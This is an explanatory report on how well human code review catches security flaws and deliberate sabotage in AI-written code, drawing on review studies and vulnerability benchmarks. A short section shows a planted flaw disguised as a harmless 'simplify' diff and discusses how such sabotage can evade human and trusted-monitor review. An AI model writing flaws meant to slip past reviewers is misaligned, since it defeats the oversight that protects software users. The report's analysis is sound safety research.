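# Whether human code review catches subtle flaws and sabotage in AI-written code

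## What is code review, and what counts as catching a flaw?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the software. Companies and volunteer projects rely on it to find mistakes that automated tests miss. For most of its history, people both wrote and reviewed the code. AI systems now write a large share of new code, but a person usually still reviews it first.

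The best-known figures for that share come from the companies themselves. Anthropic told investors that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said its engineers approve that code, according to EconoTimes's *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

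Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a whole set of edits, and the count comes from internal records, as Infobae noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The company concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since called the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that the company touches (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). No one has measured the share of code that AI writes across the industry.

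### One change, from first edit to merge

Take a shop whose website needs a box where customers type how many of an item they want. A developer gives the job to a coding agent, an AI system that plans, edits files, runs code and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. The agent's first edit adds a function that turns the typed text into a number. (The example follows one in Alenezi's *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026).)

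```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    return int(text)
```

The agent tries the function on "3", gets the number 3, and submits its work as a pull request, or "change", which is a set of proposed edits awaiting approval. The reviewer mainly reads the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes. The diff doesn't include the code that later multiplies the quantity by the price, because the agent didn't edit it, so a reviewer who wants to see that code has to open it separately.

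Automated tests come next. These small programs call the new code and compare its output with the expected output. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, test workflows do not start automatically when the company's own agent, Copilot, submits a change. A person first has to look at the change and press a button, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, though a project can switch this precaution off (GitHub, *Review output from Copilot*).

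In the shop's case, the tests pass. The reviewer wonders what happens if a customer types "-3", sees that the function returns minus three, and comments on that line. The agent adds a check that rejects numbers below zero. Zero still gets through, so the reviewer comments again, and the agent corrects the check. The reviewer approves the change, and the developer merges it into the main codebase.

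When someone asks Copilot to write a change, GitHub does not count that person's approval toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. In *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), GitHub announced a setting that lets an AI reviewer, a system that reads a change and reports problems in it, give a required approval. The setting is off by default, but if a project turns it on and requires only one approval, a change can be merged without any human reading it. A rule that requires approval therefore does not guarantee full review coverage (the share of merged changes that a person other than the author has examined).

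### From formal inspection to lighter review

Code review was once a much more elaborate procedure. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, the classic account from 1976, describes the method Fagan introduced at IBM. A team of about four people (a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester) studied the material separately and then met to go through it. One of them paraphrased the program aloud, covering every piece of logic, while the others looked for errors. They noted each error and left the author to repair it after the meeting. The moderator then checked every repair, and if more than 5% of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again. Sessions lasted at most two hours because people found fewer errors after that.

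For operating-system code, Fagan gave a pace of 125 lines an hour for private preparation and 150 for the meeting. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) assembled changes from 98 open-source projects in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, and the median change added or removed 189 lines. At Fagan's pace, four people would spend a total of about eleven working hours reviewing a change of that size, not counting repairs.

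Few projects could spend that much effort on every change, so the process became less formal. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), define modern code review as informal, tool-based, and regular. Reviewers usually don't meet. The author submits a change, the tool notifies one or more reviewers, and each reads the diff alone when they have time and leaves written comments.

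Bacchelli and Bird's study of Microsoft also asked 873 programmers why they review code. Finding defects was the first reason for 44% of them, and 39% chose improving the code, meaning making it more readable and consistent. Others named spreading knowledge of the code, or keeping the team aware of changes so that nobody could alter the program in secret. Bacchelli and Bird then sorted 570 review comments, five of which concerned security. Improvements to style and structure made up 29% of the comments, and defects made up 14%.

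Those counts show what reviewers paid attention to, but not what share of defects they caught, because a defect that everybody missed leaves no comment. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners what kinds of problems they look for, and only 9 named security before the survey mentioned it.

Later writers draw opposite lessons from this research. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper in favour of handing inspection to coding agents, stresses that human review is mainly valuable for shared knowledge and maintainable code. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) argues that finding defects is the core of the practice, on the grounds that managers and programmers say it is. The two claims are compatible because the first is about what reviews deliver and the second is about what people expect of them.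 A team that counts on review to keep its software secure is relying on what people expect of review rather than on what it mainly delivers.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and planted flaws

An ordinary bug makes a program do the wrong thing without giving anyone a useful way to exploit it. In the function below, shipping should be free for orders of 50 or more, according to the comment, but the code still charges the fee on an order of exactly 50.

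```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    # Orders of 50 or more ship free
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5
```

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what it should not. The agent's first version of the quantity function contained one by accident:

```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    return int(text)  # accepts "-3"
```

A silent defect is a flaw in code that runs and passes the available tests, so nothing signals its presence. For example, an online shop's checkout code might multiply price by quantity without rejecting negative quantities. A customer who orders minus three lamps could then take the price of three lamps off the bill. The flaw goes unnoticed because honest customers never enter a negative quantity and the tests use only sensible ones.

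A planted flaw is there because somebody wanted it there. Sabotage means putting a flaw into code on purpose while appearing to do the assigned work, and a backdoor is a planted flaw that gives hidden access. Imagine that the shop's code already has the correct check, and that a later change arrives under the title "Simplify quantity parsing":

```diff
 def parse_quantity(text):
-    quantity = int(text)
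-    if quantity <= 0:
-        raise ValueError("quantity must be positive")
-    return quantity
+    return int(text)
```

The function is now the same as the careless one. A well-meaning author who believed that the web page already rejected negative numbers could have submitted the same diff with the same title. The sabotage differs from the accident only in the reason for the edit, which the diff does not contain. A trusted monitor (an AI reviewer assumed not to be working against its operators) must judge from the same lines.

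This helps the reviewer in one way, because they can object to the missing check without guessing at anyone's motives. But a saboteur can choose the flaw and how it is written to get past the reviewer, so reviewers who catch accidental vulnerabilities may still miss planted ones.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Measuring a reviewer's performance takes two numbers. Suppose a reviewer receives ten changes, four with one flaw each and six with none, and flags five of the ten.

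| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a flaw | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sound changes | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer finds, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly flags, here 2 out of 6, or 33%. The flaw that the reviewer missed is an escaped flaw, meaning one that is still in the change when the project merges it after review.

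Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate is very useful by itself, because a reviewer can score perfectly on either one without telling flawed changes from sound ones. A reviewer who flags all ten changes catches every flaw but also sends back every sound change, while one who approves all ten raises no false alarms but misses every flaw.

### What studies count as a catch

Studies define "flagged" more or less strictly. Under the most lenient test, the reviewer only has to comment near the flaw. A remark that `text` is a poor variable name would pass because it is on the right line. A senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird about similar misses, in which reviewers commented on formatting but overlooked security problems in the same change.

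Under a stricter test, a comment counts only if it explains the cause of the flaw, which someone has to judge from the wording. Yang and colleagues, who test AI reviewers on known bugs, use three language models as judges. The models compare each of the reviewer's findings with the description of the bug and decide by majority. The researchers also judged 40 reviews themselves and agreed with the models almost every time.

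Other studies look at whether the reviewer blocked the change. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. If a project requires reviews, a request for changes from someone with write access stops the merge until the same person approves, according to GitHub's *About pull request reviews*. But GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states that owners and administrators can merge a change that has no approving review. Blocking is an imperfect measure of detection for this reason, and also because reviewers sometimes understand a flaw and let it pass, or block a change for a different reason without noticing the flaw.

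Catching a flaw protects the software's users only if someone then fixes it. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that code authors merely acknowledge many of the security concerns that reviewers raise, or merge the change with the discussion unresolved. Even a closed discussion is weak evidence of a fix. Alenezi used artificial histories of small programs to test a simple rule that treats a comment as settled once the line under it has changed. The rule wrongly marked the problem as solved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still there. Because the histories were artificial, that number does not estimate how often this happens in real projects, but the ways it can happen are familiar. A first repair might block negative quantities but not zero, or someone might undo a correct repair months later by editing a function that it depends on.

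The detection rate can depend heavily on the test used. In the earlier example, the reviewer flagged three of the four flawed changes. On the first, the reviewer only criticised a variable's name. On the second, the reviewer explained the flaw but approved the change, trusting the author to fix it later, which never happened. On the third, the reviewer explained the flaw, requested changes, and then accepted a repair that did not handle zero. The detection rate is 75% if a comment near the flaw is enough, 50% if the reviewer must explain the flaw, 25% if the reviewer must also block the change, and 0% if the flaw must be correctly repaired.

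### Seeded flaws and project records

All of these rates divide by the number of flaws present, which nobody knows for ordinary code. Researchers therefore add flaws to the code themselves, called seeded flaws, so that they know what reviewers should find. If they seed twenty and a reviewer finds eight, the detection rate for those flaws is 40%. They can also give the same flaw to a hundred reviewers and vary the instructions or the tools.

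The alternative is to use a project's records, which include only the flaws that somebody found. Fagan defined "error detection efficiency" as the errors found by inspection divided by all errors present beforehand, which is the same as the detection rate. His best case, a business program at the insurer Aetna, scored 82%. Inspections of the design and code had found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found 8 more, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none, so he took the total to be 46. If another 10 per thousand had gone undiscovered, the true rate would have been 68%. Six months of use is a reasonable test for errors that disrupt routine work such as payroll, but a poor one for vulnerabilities, which can go unnoticed until someone enters an unexpected value, such as a negative quantity in an order.

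Modern studies search the records far more thoroughly but have the same limit. Yang and colleagues collected bugs that reviewers pointed out and authors then fixed, along with bugs discovered only after the merge. For each bug found after the merge, they treated the last change to the lines altered by the fix as its source. This method is noisy, since that change may have been a harmless cleanup, so they filtered the results with a language model. When they checked 40 of the final cases by hand, 37 held up. A detection rate on such a collection is the share of *eventually discovered* bugs that a reviewer finds. False alarms are even harder to count, because a comment that matches nothing in the record may point to a real flaw that nobody wrote down.

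Seeded flaws are less realistic than natural ones, which is why *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* prefers documented defects to injected ones. Researchers decide how hard the seeded flaws are, and a score on twenty missing input checks is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch flaws that emerge only when distant parts of a program interact. But seeding is almost the only way to measure how often reviewers catch sabotage, because a saboteur who succeeds leaves no bug report. Copying a common mistake into a change tests whether reviewers catch accidents, so a test for sabotage needs flaws that someone wrote to get past them.

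## How often do reviewers find security flaws in code written by people, and why do they miss them?

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether human reviewers notice a flaw much like the unchecked quantity in the shop example. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 146 people reviewed a change of about 140 lines of Java to a program that manages employees' vacations. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The researchers said only that they wanted to improve code review, without mentioning security.

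### An unchecked number and a famous mistake

Each participant received one of two versions of the change at random. In one version, the program accepted a whole number from the user without checking its range, so that a negative number gave the user an unfair advantage. In the other, the program built a database command by pasting the user's text into it. A simplified version in Python looks like this:

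```python
query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + employee_id + "'"
```

Someone who types `' OR '1'='1` in place of an employee number changes the meaning of the command, and the database returns every employee. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and in a well-known web comic. A reviewer could have found either flaw from the diff alone.

Of the 80 reviewers who received the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 (21%) of the 66 who received the unchecked number. Braz and colleagues report 18% for the unchecked number in their text, but the counts in their table give 21%.

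The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 reviewers who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. That raised the totals to 81% for the SQL injection and 32% for the unchecked number. Sixty of the 146 participants never found the flaw, and 45 of them had the version with the unchecked number.

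Part of the improvement may have come from reading the code twice, since the experiment had no group that looked again without a warning. But participants who found the SQL injection only on the second look most often said they had needed a reminder to think about security, which suggests the warning helped. It was less useful to people who thought they were already done. Several reviewers who missed the unchecked number had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had put in the code, for the vulnerability.

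### What happens when someone asks for a security review

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of a reminder in *Less is More* by giving it to some reviewers and not to others. They recruited 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that register new users on a website. They planted two flaws in it. When a certain database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

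The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability, and two of those three also had a security checklist to work through.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
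| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made the odds of detecting a flaw eight times higher. The odds are the chance of detection divided by the chance of no detection. Their abstract describes this odds ratio as an eightfold increase in probability, which is incorrect. Without a mention of security, 8 reviewers found at least one flaw and 25 found none. In the three groups with the security instruction, 84 found at least one and 33 found none.

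$$\frac{84/33}{8/25} = \frac{2.55}{0.32} \approx 8$$

The probability of finding at least one flaw tripled, from 24% to 72%. The eightfold increase was in the odds, and the probability could not have risen that much because eight times 24% is more than 100%. Braz and colleagues also reported an odds ratio for the 2021 experiment when they wrote that developers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the unchecked number. The probability was about three times as high.

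A threefold increase is still large for a few sentences of instruction, but it comes from a single review. Reviewers may stop noticing the reminder if a project prints it on every change.

The checklists added no significant gain, even though the researchers had tailored the seven-item version to this change. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the MD5 results (68% with the short checklist, 61% without one) are consistent with one. Some participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review. Others didn't know enough to use it. One reviewer with a checklist had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice, so a question about whether the method was safe would not have helped.

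Reviewers miss many vulnerabilities even when they are looking for them. In an older experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No developer found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Braz and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that security review is not very effective.

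That last result is a reason for caution about the threefold increase. Braz and colleagues do not report false alarm rates for either experiment, so the reviewers who looked for security flaws may also have objected to sound code more often. A team that adopts the instruction would want to know how much extra work such objections cause.

Adding reviewers also raises the detection rate. If each reviewer has a 21% chance of noticing the unchecked number and they all work separately, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 38% with two reviewers and just over 90% with ten. These figures are optimistic for a real team, because colleagues with the same training and habits tend to overlook the same things.

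### What the records of real projects show

Few code review comments concern security. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that about 1% of review comments in Google's Chromium browser project did. For *SeRe*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to pick out security-related reviews from popular GitHub projects. It selected 6,732 of 373,824 reviews, or 1.8%. The share was similar at Microsoft, where Bacchelli and Bird counted five security comments out of 570.

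Security comments are rare, but they cover many kinds of weakness. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, studied 135,560 comments from two open-source projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP, and found that reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of security weakness. Someone on these projects can therefore recognise most kinds of weakness, but comment counts don't show whether the person reviewing a given change will recognise the weakness in it.

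Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, came closer by studying flaws that reviewers missed as well as ones they caught. They used a case-control design, common in medicine, in which researchers start with two groups that had different outcomes and look back for what else differed. They compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which the reviewers approved a change that introduced one. All the reviews came from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose rules require review of every change.

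The two groups can't be combined to show that reviewers caught 516 of 890 flaws, or 58%, because the researchers gathered them in different ways. They found the catches by searching the comments on 404,878 changes for 105 words such as "overflow" and "attack", then reading the matches. They found the misses by taking security bugs that the project had later fixed and tracing each one back to the changes that introduced it. Using more search words would have added catches and raised the 58%, even if reviewers had done no better. Neither group includes flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

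Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws they could recognise from a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function or a wrong calculation of how much memory to reserve. They were more likely to miss flaws in input validation, in authentication, and in how long a program keeps using a resource. Given one review that caught a flaw and one that missed a flaw, a statistical model using 18 features of each review could tell which was which about 91% of the time.

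In the model, reviewers were more likely to catch a security flaw when the review took longer, when the change was a bug fix, and when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. They were less likely to catch one when the change touched many directories, when the same file had been changed many times before, and when the reviewer had done many reviews before. The last result surprised Paul and colleagues. The project may give its hardest changes to its most experienced people, or people with many reviews to do may spend less time on each.

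The model cannot distinguish between such explanations, and cause and effect may be reversed in some of its associations. For instance, catching a flaw can lengthen a review, because the author has to fix the code and the reviewer has to review it again.

Comparisons between whole projects have the same weakness. Thompson and Wagner studied more than three thousand open-source projects, and Braz and colleagues summarise the study's conclusion as "code review reduces security bugs". Zhao and colleagues use safer wording, describing the result as a negative correlation between review coverage and vulnerabilities. Thompson (2017), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, also describes relationships between the two.

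A project that reviews most of its changes probably differs in other ways from one that doesn't. It may have more experienced programmers, better tests or more money, any of which could reduce vulnerabilities on its own. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Vulnerability counts also depend on how hard people look, so a neglected project can seem safer than it is. The correlation is consistent with review preventing some vulnerabilities, which the experiments make plausible anyway, but a team can't use it to estimate how many it would prevent by reviewing more of its changes.

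### Why reviewers miss flaws

The best-supported explanation for why reviewers miss security flaws is that they are thinking about something else. Braz and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to receive the security instruction, and detection tripled among those who did. A large share of the uninstructed reviewers must therefore have been able to find the flaw but were not looking for it. One of them admitted to checking structure and readability instead of security.

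Hardly any of the 182 practitioners Braz and Bacchelli surveyed named security unprompted, but once the survey mentioned it, 111 said that they always consider it. Of the ten developers they interviewed, seven assumed that another team or part of the system was handling security, and two paid little attention to it because their code was for internal use. Incentives may also play a part. Of the survey respondents, 126 said that their company or project expects developers to ensure security during review, but only 43 felt that its leaders give them credit for doing so.

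Reviewers told to look for security flaws can still miss them because they don't know what the flaws look like. Of the reviewers who received the security instruction without a checklist, 54% missed the password in the log and 39% missed MD5. Those who missed MD5 mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Insufficient knowledge and training was also the most common difficulty people described in the survey, with 44 mentions.

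The evidence for this cause is weaker because it rests on self-reports and correlations. In the 2021 experiment, for example, reviewers who were familiar with vulnerabilities or had taken security courses found more of them. Neither experiment tested the cause directly by training a random half of the reviewers and comparing them with the rest.

The unchecked quantity is hard to see because the flaw is a missing check. Nothing is wrong with the line `return int(text)` itself, so a reviewer has to imagine a customer who types "-3". The SQL injection, by contrast, is visible in the code, in a pattern that many programmers have learned to distrust. The gap between 21% and 65% could therefore mean that missing lines are harder to notice than bad ones.

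But the two flaws also differ in how well known they are, and the 2022 results suggest that this matters more. The name "MD5" and the line that wrote the password to the log were both visible in the code. Without the security instruction, reviewers found MD5 21% of the time, the same rate as for the unchecked number, and the logged password only 3% of the time. This comparison is rough because the changes and the participants were different. To isolate the effect of a missing line, researchers would need to compare two equally obscure flaws, one visible and one caused by an omission.

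Some flaws can't be found by reading the diff alone, because they depend on code outside it. For example, a change might make a program release a piece of memory earlier than before, while a file the change doesn't touch still uses that memory afterward. Every line in the diff can be correct, and the reviewer will notice the problem only if they know about the other file or search for it.

The Chromium OS reviews support this explanation, since reviewers there more often missed flaws that required understanding more of the program. Developers also complained to Braz and Bacchelli that reviewers see only part of an application, and that vulnerabilities may lie in outside libraries. Neither of the online experiments tested this explanation, because in both, the change contained everything a reviewer needed, so that no participant would have an advantage from already knowing the code.

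Reviewers have to remember more when a change covers many files. If the change also renames variables, fixes a bug and adds a feature, they must work out which edits belong together. In the Chromium OS data, flaws were more likely to escape review when a change touched more files and directories. This is only a correlation, and large changes may also contain subtler flaws. The online experiments used single-purpose changes of 137 to 160 lines, and Braz and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to larger or mixed changes.

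The size of a change matters partly because reading takes time. At Fagan's preparation pace of 125 lines an hour, the 160 lines in the 2022 experiment would take about 77 minutes. A thousand-line change would take eight hours, which means at least four sittings under his two-hour limit. A modern reviewer with better tools might reasonably go faster.

Some newer evidence suggests that hurrying makes reviewers miss flaws. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, and people with longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither factor made a significant difference for MD5, perhaps because anyone who knows that MD5 is unsafe recognises the name at once, while finding the log flaw requires following the password through the code. The researchers did not assign reading times at random, so careful reviewers may have been slower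 and better, and those who found a flaw may have taken longer because they had to write it up.

Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a target more often when it rarely appears. After looking through hundreds of harmless images, they come to expect another and stop searching sooner. Code reviewers might fall into the same habit, because most changes contain no serious vulnerability.

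The experiments described here did not test this on code. Everyone in the two online experiments reviewed a single flawed change, so they had no chance to get used to sound ones. Reading code also differs from scanning a picture, because the reviewer has to work out what the program does as well as spot the flaw. A proper test would hide the same flaw among a few sound changes for some reviewers and among hundreds for others. If the effect carries over to code, reviewers who approve sound changes all day will miss more flaws than the participants in these experiments.

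### Would a project's own reviewers do better?

Participants in the online experiments were volunteers, rewarded with a five-dollar donation to charity. They read unfamiliar code alone and could not question its author. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more attentive when reviewing changes to their own project, because more is at stake. Such reviewers may also know which values reach a function and what has gone wrong there before. The Chromium OS data give this some support, since reviewers who had often exchanged reviews with the author caught more flaws.

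In other respects the experiments were easier than real work. The changes were short and the flaws were visible in the diff. The researchers also removed people who did not take the task seriously. In the 2021 experiment, 146 of the 472 people who opened the first page were included in the results, so the participants were probably more motivated than average. A working reviewer may be on the tenth change of the day, and developers told Braz and Bacchelli that fatigue, interruptions and time pressure lower their attention.

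The evidence on reviewing experience is also mixed. Long experience of reviewing for Chromium OS was associated with missing more flaws, but in the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often were better at finding the flaw.

A project's own reviewers probably do better than 21% at finding a flaw that is visible in a short diff, at least when they are fresh and know the author's work. Neither online experiment provides a detection rate for flaws that depend on several files, but the Chromium OS reviews suggest that even people who know the project often miss them. The effect of asking reviewers to look for security flaws is more likely to carry over to real projects than any of the percentages, because it depends on a habit that working developers say they have.

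## How many security flaws does AI-written code contain?

The number of flaws that escape review depends on how many the code contains and how many the reviewer finds. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic count of security flaws in AI-written code. They tested the original GitHub Copilot, which suggested lines of code as a programmer typed. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one, and threw out suggestions with serious syntax errors. Of the 1,689 programs that remained, about 40% were vulnerable.

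The researchers designed each unfinished program so that a naive completion could contain one particular flaw. They checked only for that flaw, using CodeQL (a scanner that searches source code for known weaknesses) where they could and reading the code themselves where they couldn't. Programs passed even if they had some other flaw, or were safe but didn't do what they were supposed to. The 40% figure therefore describes an early tool on tasks where it was easy to go wrong, and is weak evidence about ordinary code.

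Some studies of the security of AI-written code give models tasks where security flaws are likely, some test whether finished software both works and is secure, and some examine code in public repositories. Their results range from 12% to almost 80%, largely because they count different things.

### Tasks that invite a flaw

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the same kind of test that the security company gives each new generation of models. In each of 80 tasks, a model completes a function in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python from a comment explaining what the function should do. The model can write the function safely or with one of four known flaws, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then checks the code with its own scanner. In the spring, 45% of the completed functions contained a flaw. In July, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But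 Not Safer* (2026) put the average at 44%.

The four flaws gave very different results. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models avoided SQL injection in 83% of tasks and weak cryptography in 87%, but cross-site scripting in only 15% and log injection in 12%. A website has a cross-site scripting flaw if it displays text from one user in a way that makes another user's browser run it as a program. Log injection affects the site's own records:

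```python
log.info("Login failed for " + username)
```

Someone who enters a username containing a line break can add a false log entry below the real one, perhaps to make it look as if an administrator had logged in.

The overall pass rate depends on the mix of flaws in the test. Models would have passed 85% of the time if Veracode had tested only for SQL injection and cryptography flaws, and less than 14% of the time if it had tested only for the other two. The test has the same number of tasks for each flaw, so the overall pass rate should equal the average of the four rates, which is 49%. Veracode reports 56%, presumably because it used a different set of models or a different weighting for that figure.

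According to Veracode, the gap exists because a model can avoid SQL injection by copying a familiar pattern but must track where text came from to avoid cross-site scripting. The test may also contribute, because a model completing a single function can't determine whether other code has already made the text safe, and neither can a scanner that examines only that function. Veracode has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for finding and fixing these flaws.

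In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tried to prove that the flaws were real instead of relying on a scanner's patterns. They too have a commercial interest, because they founded the company whose tool they used. They gave seven models 500 programming requests each, and the tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs the models wrote. The rate was 87% for requests involving integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for handling input, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography.

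The most typical flaw looks like this in the language C:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, a result of 2³² or more wraps around and starts again from zero. The tool passes the calculation to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a mathematical condition, and asks whether any `n` makes the result wrap. One such value is 2³⁰ + 1:

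$$4 \times (2^{30} + 1) = 2^{32} + 4 \equiv 4 \pmod{2^{32}}$$

Pearce and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a shopping-list program that, like the shop's quantity function, lacks a check. It asks how many items the user wants and reserves memory for them without checking the answer. If the answer is more than a billion, the program can reserve only four bytes, enough for one number, and then write more than a billion numbers there.

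The solver found a dangerous value for 1,055 of the flaws, and the rest were identified by pattern matching. Blain and Noiseux also tried to trigger seven selected flaws by running the code, and succeeded with six.

The proofs show that a dangerous value exists, but not that an attacker could get it into the program. They also assume 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers would do this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, so the value above would not wrap. The seven models included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 but not the strongest model from each company.

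### Software that works but is not secure

*BaxBench* (2025) tests AI-written programs for both function and security, because a security flaw matters little in a program that doesn't work and that nobody will merge. In each of its 392 tasks, a model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The researchers ran functional tests on each program and then attacked it. The best of 11 models produced a correct and secure program 35% of the time, and the attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs.

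A successful attack is much better evidence of a flaw than a scanner's warning. But a program that survives the prepared attacks may still have a flaw that none of them target. The tasks are also simpler than much real work, since the model writes a small program from scratch in response to a single prompt.

The SusVibes benchmark is closer to what coding agents do in practice. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected 186 requests for new features in real open-source projects and gave them to agents. SWE-Agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced a working solution for 57% of the requests, but a solution that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions therefore had a security flaw.

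Newer agents produce working code more often than secure code. The security company Endor Labs keeps a public ranking based on the same tasks. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* reports that in April 2026, GPT-5.5 in the programming tool Cursor solved 84.9% of the tasks, but only 24.0% securely. The software company Uvik summarizes a later version of the ranking in a page also titled *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. In that version, Cursor with Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks solved securely, at 29.0%, and the median across 24 combinations was 14.8%.

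The 61-point gap between the two GPT-5.5 scores consists of silent defects, which only a security test or a careful reader would reveal.

These tasks are harder than average because Zhao and colleagues chose requests for which a human programmer had originally committed vulnerable code. The scoring has also had errors. In *Recall Not Reasoning*, Endor Labs reports that one solution counted as secure even though it failed the only test for the security flaw. The scoring program accepted up to three failed tests, to allow for unreliable ones, without checking which had failed. Endor Labs also found that information leaked into the agents' working files. Both problems could make agents look more secure than they are. The SusVibes team has since released a stronger version of the dataset.

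### AI-written code in public repositories

In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) examined 7,703 files on GitHub whose authors credited an AI tool. In 12.1% of the files, they identified at least one flaw that matched an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of security weaknesses.

Some files in which the analysis found no flaw may still have one. The sample is also unusual, because ChatGPT accounts for 91.5% of the files and only files whose authors mentioned the AI tool could be included. People may have corrected the code before publishing it, in which case the 12.1% measures what was left after some human review.

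An earlier study, *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), examined shorter pieces of code from public projects. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, cites its rates of security weaknesses as 29.5% for Python and 24.2% for JavaScript. The rates found in two studies of published code can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on how the researchers select the code and look for flaws.

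### How 45% of tasks and 12% of files can both be right

The main results look contradictory only if the middle column of this table is ignored.

| Study | Unit | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Functions that invite one of four flaws | 45% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Programs for security-sensitive requests | 56% |
| *BaxBench* | Small web backends that work | about 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | Working additions to existing projects | 79% |
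| Schreiber and Tippe | Public files that credit an AI tool | 12% |

Suppose that a project has 1,000 AI-written files. In 267 of them, the code does something that invites a flaw, such as displaying a user's text or encrypting a password. The other 733 do harmless jobs, such as formatting dates. If the model goes wrong in 45% of the risky files and in none of the others, the share of all files with a flaw is:

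$$\frac{0.45 \times 267 + 0 \times 733}{1000} \approx \frac{120}{1000} = 12\%$$

The number 267 is invented to make the two rates agree, and none of these studies measured the real share of risky files. The studies also used different models and ways of finding flaws, so the difference between the two rates probably has several causes.

A reviewer checks a whole change, which may contain several files. If each file independently had a 12% chance of containing a flaw, a change with ten new files would have a 72% chance of containing at least one. Flaws probably cluster in certain files and projects, which would make the real figure lower. A project that displays and stores a lot of user data probably has more flaws than one that mostly does calculations.

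### Is AI-written code less secure than human code?

Most of these studies can't be used to compare AI with human programmers because no people did the same tasks. SusVibes doesn't allow a fair comparison either. Programmers had already written each feature, but Zhao and colleagues selected the tasks because those programmers' code had security flaws, so the human score is zero by design.

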